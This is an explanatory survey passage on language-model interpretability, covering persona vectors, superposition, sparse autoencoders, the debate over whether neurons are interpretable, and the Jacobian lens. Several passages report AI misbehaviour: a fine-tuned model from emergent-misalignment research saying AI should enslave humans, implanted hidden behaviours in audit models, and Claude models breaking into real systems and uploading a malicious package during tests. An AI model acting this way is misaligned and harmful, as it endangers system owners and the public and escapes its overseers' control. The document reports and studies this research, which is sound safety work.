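The idea is older than these audits. Ajayi and colleagues trace it to work from 2022 and 2023 by janus, Murray Shanahan and others. A language model learns from text by many people, and representing what kind of person is writing and what they want helps it predict what each will write next. Further training then makes the model usually speak as one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, the model can still play many characters with different aims, so asking for "the model's goal" is a bit like asking what single goal all of an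 actor's roles share. Ajayi and colleagues note that later experiments linked these characters to stable internal representations.

To implant a behaviour in half of AuditBench's models, Sheshadri and colleagues trained them on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of an assistant called PRISM-4. The documents described the behaviour, but no conversation demonstrated it. When a prompt then told such a model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents said PRISM-4 would. Telling a model who it was also changed its work in the writing experiments, where calling it a "world-class" writer or translator instead of a "skilled" one produced the better text 61.2% of the time. Offering it something it "preferred" did not change its work.

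The best-known evidence was found by accident in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. When they kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model no longer misbehaved on unrelated questions.

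A change in the assistant's character would explain that difference, but a collection of narrow coding rules wouldn't. Someone who quietly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, while someone who provides it for a class is being helpful. Training can make the bad code more likely by making the assistant's character more malicious, which affects its other answers too. Researchers at OpenAI later found a feature in GPT-4o that was active on text by morally dubious characters and became more active after this kind of training. Strengthening the feature made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

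Runjin Chen and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2025. They prompted a model both to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, and to avoid it, then used the two sets of answers to build a steering vector, which they called a *persona vector*. Adding the vector made the model show the trait. When they trained the model on new data, how far it moved along the vector closely tracked how much of the trait it picked up. Adding the vector during training limited this change, apparently because the vector supplied some of the shift that training would otherwise have produced by changing the weights.

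Of all the internal edits tried on language models, these come closest to changing an aim while leaving ability intact. But malice is a disposition, and the vector for it doesn't specify an outcome the way a thermostat's setting does. A model steered towards malice may do little more than write what a villain would say. It's also unclear how far the persona account applies to models with long reinforcement learning on tasks, because that training could build up habits of pursuing success that are shared by every character the model plays.

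### Deciding what a model was trying to do

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

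The break-ins alone don't show what the models were trying to do. The models might have wanted to attack real targets, they might have sincerely believed they were doing an exercise in which nothing was real, or they might have been so intent on the exercise that they gave too little weight to signs that it wasn't one. Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), supported something close to the third explanation. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it counted this as misaligned behaviour. It found no attempt at concealment.

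That verdict depends on what the models believed as well as what they wanted, just as a step that looks wrong in a grid may be correct on the model's own map. The lack of concealment is evidence against a secret plan to do harm. It is weaker evidence against recklessness, because a model that has persuaded itself that it is in a simulation has no reason to conceal its actions. Tools that put activations into words, such as natural language autoencoders, might show whether a model had recognized that its target was real. Investigators could also repeat the task in a sealed copy of the internet, add increasingly obvious signs that the systems belong to someone, and see when the model stops.

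## Whether networks have concepts that people can recognise

Investigators can't ask whether a model noticed that its target was real unless the model represents something like the difference between real and simulated. Retargeting a search also requires a concept to aim it at. Some researchers expect networks to arrive at much the same concepts as people because those concepts are useful. Others think networks have such concepts but store many of them in the same neurons, so researchers have to separate them before they can read them. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raised a more worrying possibility, that a network can produce the right outputs while its internals are so broken up and tangled that no part corresponds to a concept.

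### Why networks might share people's concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing have little effect on anything far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but collisions quickly scramble their movements, so someone predicting how the air will push on a piston needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. A network that had to make such predictions should end up tracking the same few quantities.

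Wentworth and David Lorell have turned part of this idea into a theorem. If a bent coin is flipped in two batches of 10,000, someone who knows its bias (its chance of landing heads) learns nothing about one batch from the other. Either batch alone is also enough to work out the bias very closely. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a *natural latent*.

Now suppose a second observer makes the same predictions about the flips using a different quantity, M, which also accounts for everything the batches have in common. The bias estimated from one batch is always very close to the bias estimated from the other. Once M is known, though, the batches are independent, and two independent numbers can't always agree unless neither varies. So M must determine the bias, and anyone who uses M has at least an implicit concept of bias.

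An engineer would need more than this, because M might be a list of fifty numbers, and recovering the bias from them could take pages of calculation. The theorem also covers only concepts with both properties, and it is far from obvious that "what the user intends" has them.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether language models and vision models converge on similar representations. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then compared which items each model represented as most similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its results matched those of the vision models, even though it had learned from text alone. They proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality whatever kind of data they learn from.

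The highest agreement was about 0.16, where 1 means that two models agree on every item's neighbours. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the networks may partly be converging on what people notice. That would be good enough for recognising a language model's concepts, but it gives less reason to expect that people could recognise the concepts of a network that learns by playing against itself.

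### Concepts as directions

Most methods for finding concepts assume that a network represents each one as a direction in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this *linear representation hypothesis* as a sum. If the features present in an input have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and each feature has its own direction W₁, W₂ and so on, then the activations are

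x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The classic evidence is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural way for a network to represent concepts, because most of its computation is multiplying and adding. Linear probes and steering vectors also work more often than they would if the hypothesis were badly wrong.

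Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, much like the clocks that some models use for addition. If Monday is at the top of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height and differ only in horizontal position. A day therefore needs two directions rather than one, and the position along either means little without the other. When the researchers edited the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models changed their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

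Circles are a mild exception, since they lie in a flat plane that linear methods can still find. Also in 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a stranger exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a list of tokens. Some of these networks stored every token in the list along the same directions and marked its position by the size of its representation, with a different order of magnitude for each position. A method that looks only for directions would miss this. The networks were much simpler than a language model, where such an encoding is less necessary because attention layers give access to earlier tokens.

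Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which features researchers test for. Linear probes decoded the board state from the Othello network's activations well only after researchers labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

### Packing three features into two numbers

A vector of 5,000 numbers has room for only 5,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. *Superposition* is the idea that the model stores the extra features in directions that overlap slightly. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs.

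The simplest good example stores three features in two numbers, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is active, the stored numbers are 1 and 0, so the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold then turns negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The readings become inaccurate when more than one feature is active at once.

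| Active features | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a network has two numbers to represent three features, each active 1% of the time, independently of the others. If it gives the first two features a number each and ignores the third, the average squared error is 0.01. Packing all three features into the two numbers reduces the error to about 0.00015, more than 60 times smaller, because features are rarely active at the same time. If each feature were active half the time, ignoring the third would give a smaller error.

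Elhage and colleagues found that training produces this trade too. They trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was active a tenth of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Vectors with more numbers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But these were artificial features in tiny networks, and the researchers said it was very unclear how far the results applied to real ones.

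Superposition would explain why many neurons look *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the example, the first stored number changes whichever feature is active. But a neuron can look polysemantic without any packing. One way for a network to multiply x by y is to use

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

with one neuron that responds to the sum and another that responds to the difference. Someone who expected one neuron for x and one for y would find both neurons responding to both quantities, even though the network has as many neurons as it needs.

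### Using a second network to unpack them

If a network packs its concepts into overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. From 2023 to early 2025, their favourite was the sparse autoencoder. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of strengths, f, one for each item in its dictionary, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

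x̂ = Df + d

ReLU is the threshold that turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of D is the direction of one item. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to make

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many items, or using them strongly. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers keep the columns of D at a length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the second penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Nobody tells it which concepts to find, and people label the items afterwards, as they do with a transcoder's features.

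In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's activation at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

But an autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the network's own features. When the first two features in the earlier example are active together, their directions add up to a vector of length 1. A dictionary with one item per feature needs both items at full strength to rebuild this vector, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that also has an item for the combination needs only that item, for a penalty of λ. So if there is room for more items, adding one for the combination lowers the training loss, even though it matches no single feature of the network.

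In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of about 131,000 items, and only 30% had a counterpart in the other dictionary. Items also split as dictionaries grow. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, a single item for base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols) became three in a larger dictionary. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that splitting can leave an item inactive on cases it seems to cover. An item that seemed to mean "starts with S" was inactive on "short" because a separate item for "short" already accounted for its first letter.

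Two different dictionaries can both be useful, just as a road map and a relief map of the same area can. But these results mean that a dictionary is not an inventory of a network's concepts, and that a concept's absence from one is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Dictionaries also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when a leading autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. The model usually did only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

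Simpler methods often worked better than autoencoders. AxBench, a 2025 test by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts in two Gemma models and of steering the models towards them. Prompting steered the models best. Autoencoders were worse at detecting concepts than a method that subtracts the average activations on text without a concept from the average on text with it. Dana Arad and colleagues later made autoencoders two to three times better at steering by choosing features for their effect on the output rather than for the text that activates them.

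In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even types missing from its training data. Probes limited to a few of an autoencoder's features did noticeably worse on those new types, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority.

In both tests, the researchers already knew which concepts they wanted and had labelled examples, but the main attraction of autoencoders is that they might find concepts nobody thought to look for. These discoveries are harder to check, particularly since such methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes.

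### The argument that neurons are already clean

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly, but some now doubt that neurons are so tangled. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those an autoencoder learns (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped to find the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata now argues that the field misread that evidence (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026).

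Much of the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network from Google. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which appeared unrelated. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another example, a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, and later layers could supposedly recover it. Cammarata says that no later layer reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

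The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, but Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design. When he retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping the size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons that each covered a particular kind. If superposition were the main way of saving space, neurons in the small networks should have responded to both cars and unrelated things.

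Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, often with a few minor extensions of it. About 7% do two connected jobs, and he can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But the two projects used different tools and standards, so most of the difference may come from how they measured.

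Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on some choices. For example, one neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it counts as having one job or several depends on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it, and on how closely related two topics must be to count as one. Cammarata describes the score as a rough guide and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

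He usually explains a neuron's different uses as the result of growth. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons generally grow like this, someone who understands one of a neuron's uses can work out the others. But with some ingenuity, a person can find a connection between almost any two things, so the explanation needs a test that it could fail.

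*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate it. The second model distinguished these passages from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because a rough idea of the neuron's topic would often be enough.

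In a harder test, the researchers used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token. When they removed the neuron and put the simulated activations in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. They also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, but say that even these have only a few roles, which a short description can cover.

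Part of the earlier confusion about neurons may have come from looking only at what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which they translated into words with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active on both a question about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

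Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders had also done worse than such classifiers.

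### What the critics dispute

Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, who also worked on AxBench, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Cammarata has said that some people take the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

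The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), examines how many neurons a model uses at once. Tigges and colleagues had zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the blocks that each token passed through, which raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. The reply tested how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

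Even a perfect description of every neuron would not explain the whole model, because someone would still have to work out what 286,000 of them do together to produce one token. This is one way Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right. It is also consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, though inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of that claim.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour, so descriptions that work on ordinary documents may not help where they are most needed. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

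Even if nearly every neuron has one meaning, superposition may still occur in the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons in each, or about 1.6 million neurons, and they all add their outputs to a stream of 5,120 numbers. If the neurons have anything like a million different meanings, most of those meanings must overlap in the stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition occurs in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, Cammarata is right about neurons, but most probing and steering uses the residual stream and so still has to deal with overlapping directions.

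### The right picture from fractured parts

Kumar and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility, that there may be no tidy set of concepts to extract. They studied small networks that draw a picture one point at a time, taking each point's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly picked images they liked and the program bred variations from them. They then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images.

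The two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures but responded very differently to changes in their weights. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight might open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. Changing a weight in the trained network usually warped the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it separately computes things that should share one computation, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face. They also call it *entangled*, because things that should vary independently change together.

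The chess program and the book of its moves, compared earlier, gave different results on new positions, but the two skull networks agree closely at every point of the picture, so ordinary testing would find nothing wrong with either. The natural latent theorem doesn't rule out a fractured network either, since it requires only that the network's internal quantities determine a concept, however scattered those quantities are.

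The experiment is weaker evidence about large models, because it covered only a few images and each trained network learned from just one. A single picture of a skull does not show that jaws open, whereas the Picbreeder network came from a long series of related images that people had chosen. Varied data might lead a large network to develop reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues present fracture in large models as a hypothesis, and the evidence from arithmetic is mixed. Llama models use a shared core of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, code and words, which counts against fracture. But Llama-3.1-8B's patchy conversion of sums to months suggests that it learned pieces of one rule separately.

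### Concepts that people would have to learn

A network could also have coherent concepts that people don't recognise because they have never needed them. Someone who grouped whales with fish and bats with birds would think a neuron for mammals was polysemantic.

Been Kim and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether people can learn such concepts from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones, and kept those that rarely showed up in human games. Grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves but no written explanation. The grandmasters got better at solving similar puzzles. Their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, though Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether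 Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) notes that it is difficult to say how completely.

These players were some of the best in the world and had studied the game all their lives. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, although he hopes other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break them into manageable pieces. If so, an auditor who can't interpret part of a network may not know whether it is disordered or just unfamiliar.

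### Experiments that would separate the views

Superposition predicts that when two overlapping features that rarely occur together are both active, the network will misread both, just as two active features in the 120-degree example each read 0.5 instead of 1. Researchers could test this by writing text that combines such features and checking whether the errors grow with the overlap between the features' directions. If a network makes no such errors, either the features don't overlap or another part of the network corrects for the overlap.

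Cammarata's figure of 90% for neurons with one main job needs a control. Auditors could pick neurons at random, decide in advance what counts as one job, and mix in fake neurons made by combining the passages that most strongly activate each of two real ones. If raters who don't know which neurons are fake also find one main job in most of the fakes, the figure mainly measures the raters' ability to find connections. If they reject the fakes but still find one main job in about 90% of the real neurons, including on the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists, it would be hard to maintain that neurons are too tangled to interpret.

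The best evidence for natural abstractions would come from networks trained on very different data, ideally including some that people didn't produce. Researchers could use one set of concepts to fit a translation between two networks' activations, then translate a steering vector for a different concept from the first network and test whether it steers the second. If it does, the networks share more than a rough pattern of which things they represent as similar.

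Researchers could start to test for fracture by editing one concept in a model and checking whether everything that ought to depend on it changes too. If they edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also change its answers about which language the ticket sellers speak and how to get to the tower from the Colosseum. If each answer needs its own edit, the model has several separate facts where a person would have one.

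## Reading unspoken concepts from activations

Researchers have to find a concept before they can edit it, and finding it can be slow. A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary need labels. Two methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 produce words directly, without requiring anyone to work out what the weights do. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences.

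### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

At the end of a forward pass, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this last step early. If h is the stream at some position after layer ℓ, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. This works well in late layers, but in earlier ones it often produces nonsense, because the model may not yet store information in the directions that the last step reads. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction for each layer, trained to make the result match the model's final prediction.

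The tuned lens's training can hide a model's intermediate steps. On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

The Jacobian lens measures what happens to the end of the network when someone nudges the middle. A tiny change to h changes the final stream in proportion, both at the same position and at later ones. A table of numbers called a *Jacobian matrix* records how much each number in the final stream changes for each number in h. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text:

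J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the position of the nudge and t′ is any position from t onwards. The lens is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the last step reads "spider" from the first and "ant" from the second. At layer 10 the stream is (0, 3), so the logit lens gives "ant". Suppose also that raising the second number by 0.01 at this layer usually raises the first number of the final stream by 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying by J then turns (0, 3) into (6, 0), so the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

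Averaging matters because the effect of a nudge depends partly on how the model uses the information in each prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening the concept "spider" may mainly make "8" more likely. Over many texts, its most consistent effect should be to make the word "spider" more likely at some point.

### The J-space

At each layer, the Jacobian lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in the stream, so adding up enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be produced by adding up a few directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. It resembles a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in which each item corresponds to a token and is labelled with that token.

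In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they reflect the next token instead. In between, about 25 directions are typically active at once, but many of them correspond to related things. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all these layers, and one or two in any single layer.

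### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with a "Rugby" direction of equal strength, the model answered "Rugby". This result alone is unsurprising, because they had chosen directions that make the model write particular words.

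A better test uses a representation found without the lens. The researchers recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a concept, subtracted the average activations for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, so they scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

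The model can also bring a concept into the J-space on request. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its J-space in the middle of the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers. Its control is imperfect. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving it no instruction, though less often than telling it to think about the concept.

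### Silent steps towards an answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

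Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer "8" for "6" directly, by a median of about 17%. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results also appeared in the expected order, with 21 reaching the top of the readout first, then 42, then 49.

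Like the steps from Dallas to Austin, these chains aren't evidence of search. One experiment comes a little closer. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the model as happy or sad about the latest outcome. In the activations at the end of the prompt, words such as "repeat" appeared in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the model's choice. This means the model represented a decision before acting on it. But it may not have compared the two options, since a rule like "switch when sad" would be enough.

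Replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" in a couplet also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning". This suggests backward planning, which Hanna and Ameisen did not find in the couplets of smaller Qwen models.

### One concept with several uses

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether different tasks use the same representation. They made the same edit, replacing "France" with "China", on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China in all three. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the edit produced the right new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model doesn't calculate with the directions that make it write those words.

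Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if the model kept a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. It changed more than one, which is good evidence of a shared format. Any general-purpose procedure would need such a format, but a collection of separate rules could use one too. For example, one rule might look up capitals and another languages, with both taking the country from the same directions. Replacing the country would then change the input to both rules, so the edit doesn't show whether the answers are computed by shared steps, which is what Wentworth's claim about general-purpose search concerns.

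Some evidence suggests that models use shared machinery to move concepts around. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. When they planted a concept in the J-space and asked the model what it noticed, its answer named the concept 54% of the time. Zeroing those heads cut this to 9%, while zeroing random heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, zeroing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

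*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments by outside researchers, published by Anthropic. In one, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some representations are unusually accessible but doubt that these form a single system. The lens selects directions with large effects, so each direction could have wide influence through a different mechanism. The heads might also carry only part of the J-space, because their scores are averages.

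### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues tested what depends on the J-space by removing its ten most active directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. Its scores on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

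A more precise experiment used Spanish passages that never named their language. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
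| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which has a French sentence inserted, changes language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. As with probes, a reading can therefore be correct even when the model isn't using the concept to produce its answer.

Information sometimes enters the J-space only when a task requires it. The model could break lines of text at the right width with no numbers in its J-space. When someone asked how long a line was, number words appeared there, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same edit didn't move the line breaks.

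This fits Millidge's hybrid picture, in which a network uses learned rules for practised skills but needs something more flexible for unfamiliar combinations. But Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest defining a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, which would make it true by definition that only flexible tasks need it.

### Comparisons with the brain, and attempts to repeat the results

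Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a proposed explanation of conscious access in people. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and a person can report or reason about something only once it enters a small shared store that all these processes can use. The researchers are comparing function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

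Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list differences between the model and the brain. Activity in the brain loops back and sustains itself, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers once. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and an early draft of the paper hadn't shown this in a model. Gurnee and colleagues later gave Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they jumped close to one country or the other.

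The neuroscientists also suggested a test of deliberate control. The model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the implied concept from the early J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one.

Neel Nanda, whose team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory and thinks the J-space roughly approximates it. The team reproduced the results on prompts in other languages and on misspelled words, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes by the team or to Qwen being a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so in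 Qwen the "France" direction may simply have contained some of "Paris". The best evidence for silent step-by-step reasoning therefore still comes from Claude models, whose weights are private.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 stretches of text instead of 30 made little difference. The Jacobian lens's output may also partly reflect how common each token is. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a J-space, so the result is more a reason to check the lens on each new model than a refutation of the results on Claude.

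### Cleaner readouts

Two later versions reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the method traces effects backwards through the network, so errors build up less. It gives clearer words in early layers, fewer irrelevant ones, and some relevant concepts that J-lens misses. This matters for interpreting the first third of the network, where a blank readout could mean either that the model has no concepts yet that could be put into words, or that the lens fails to detect them.

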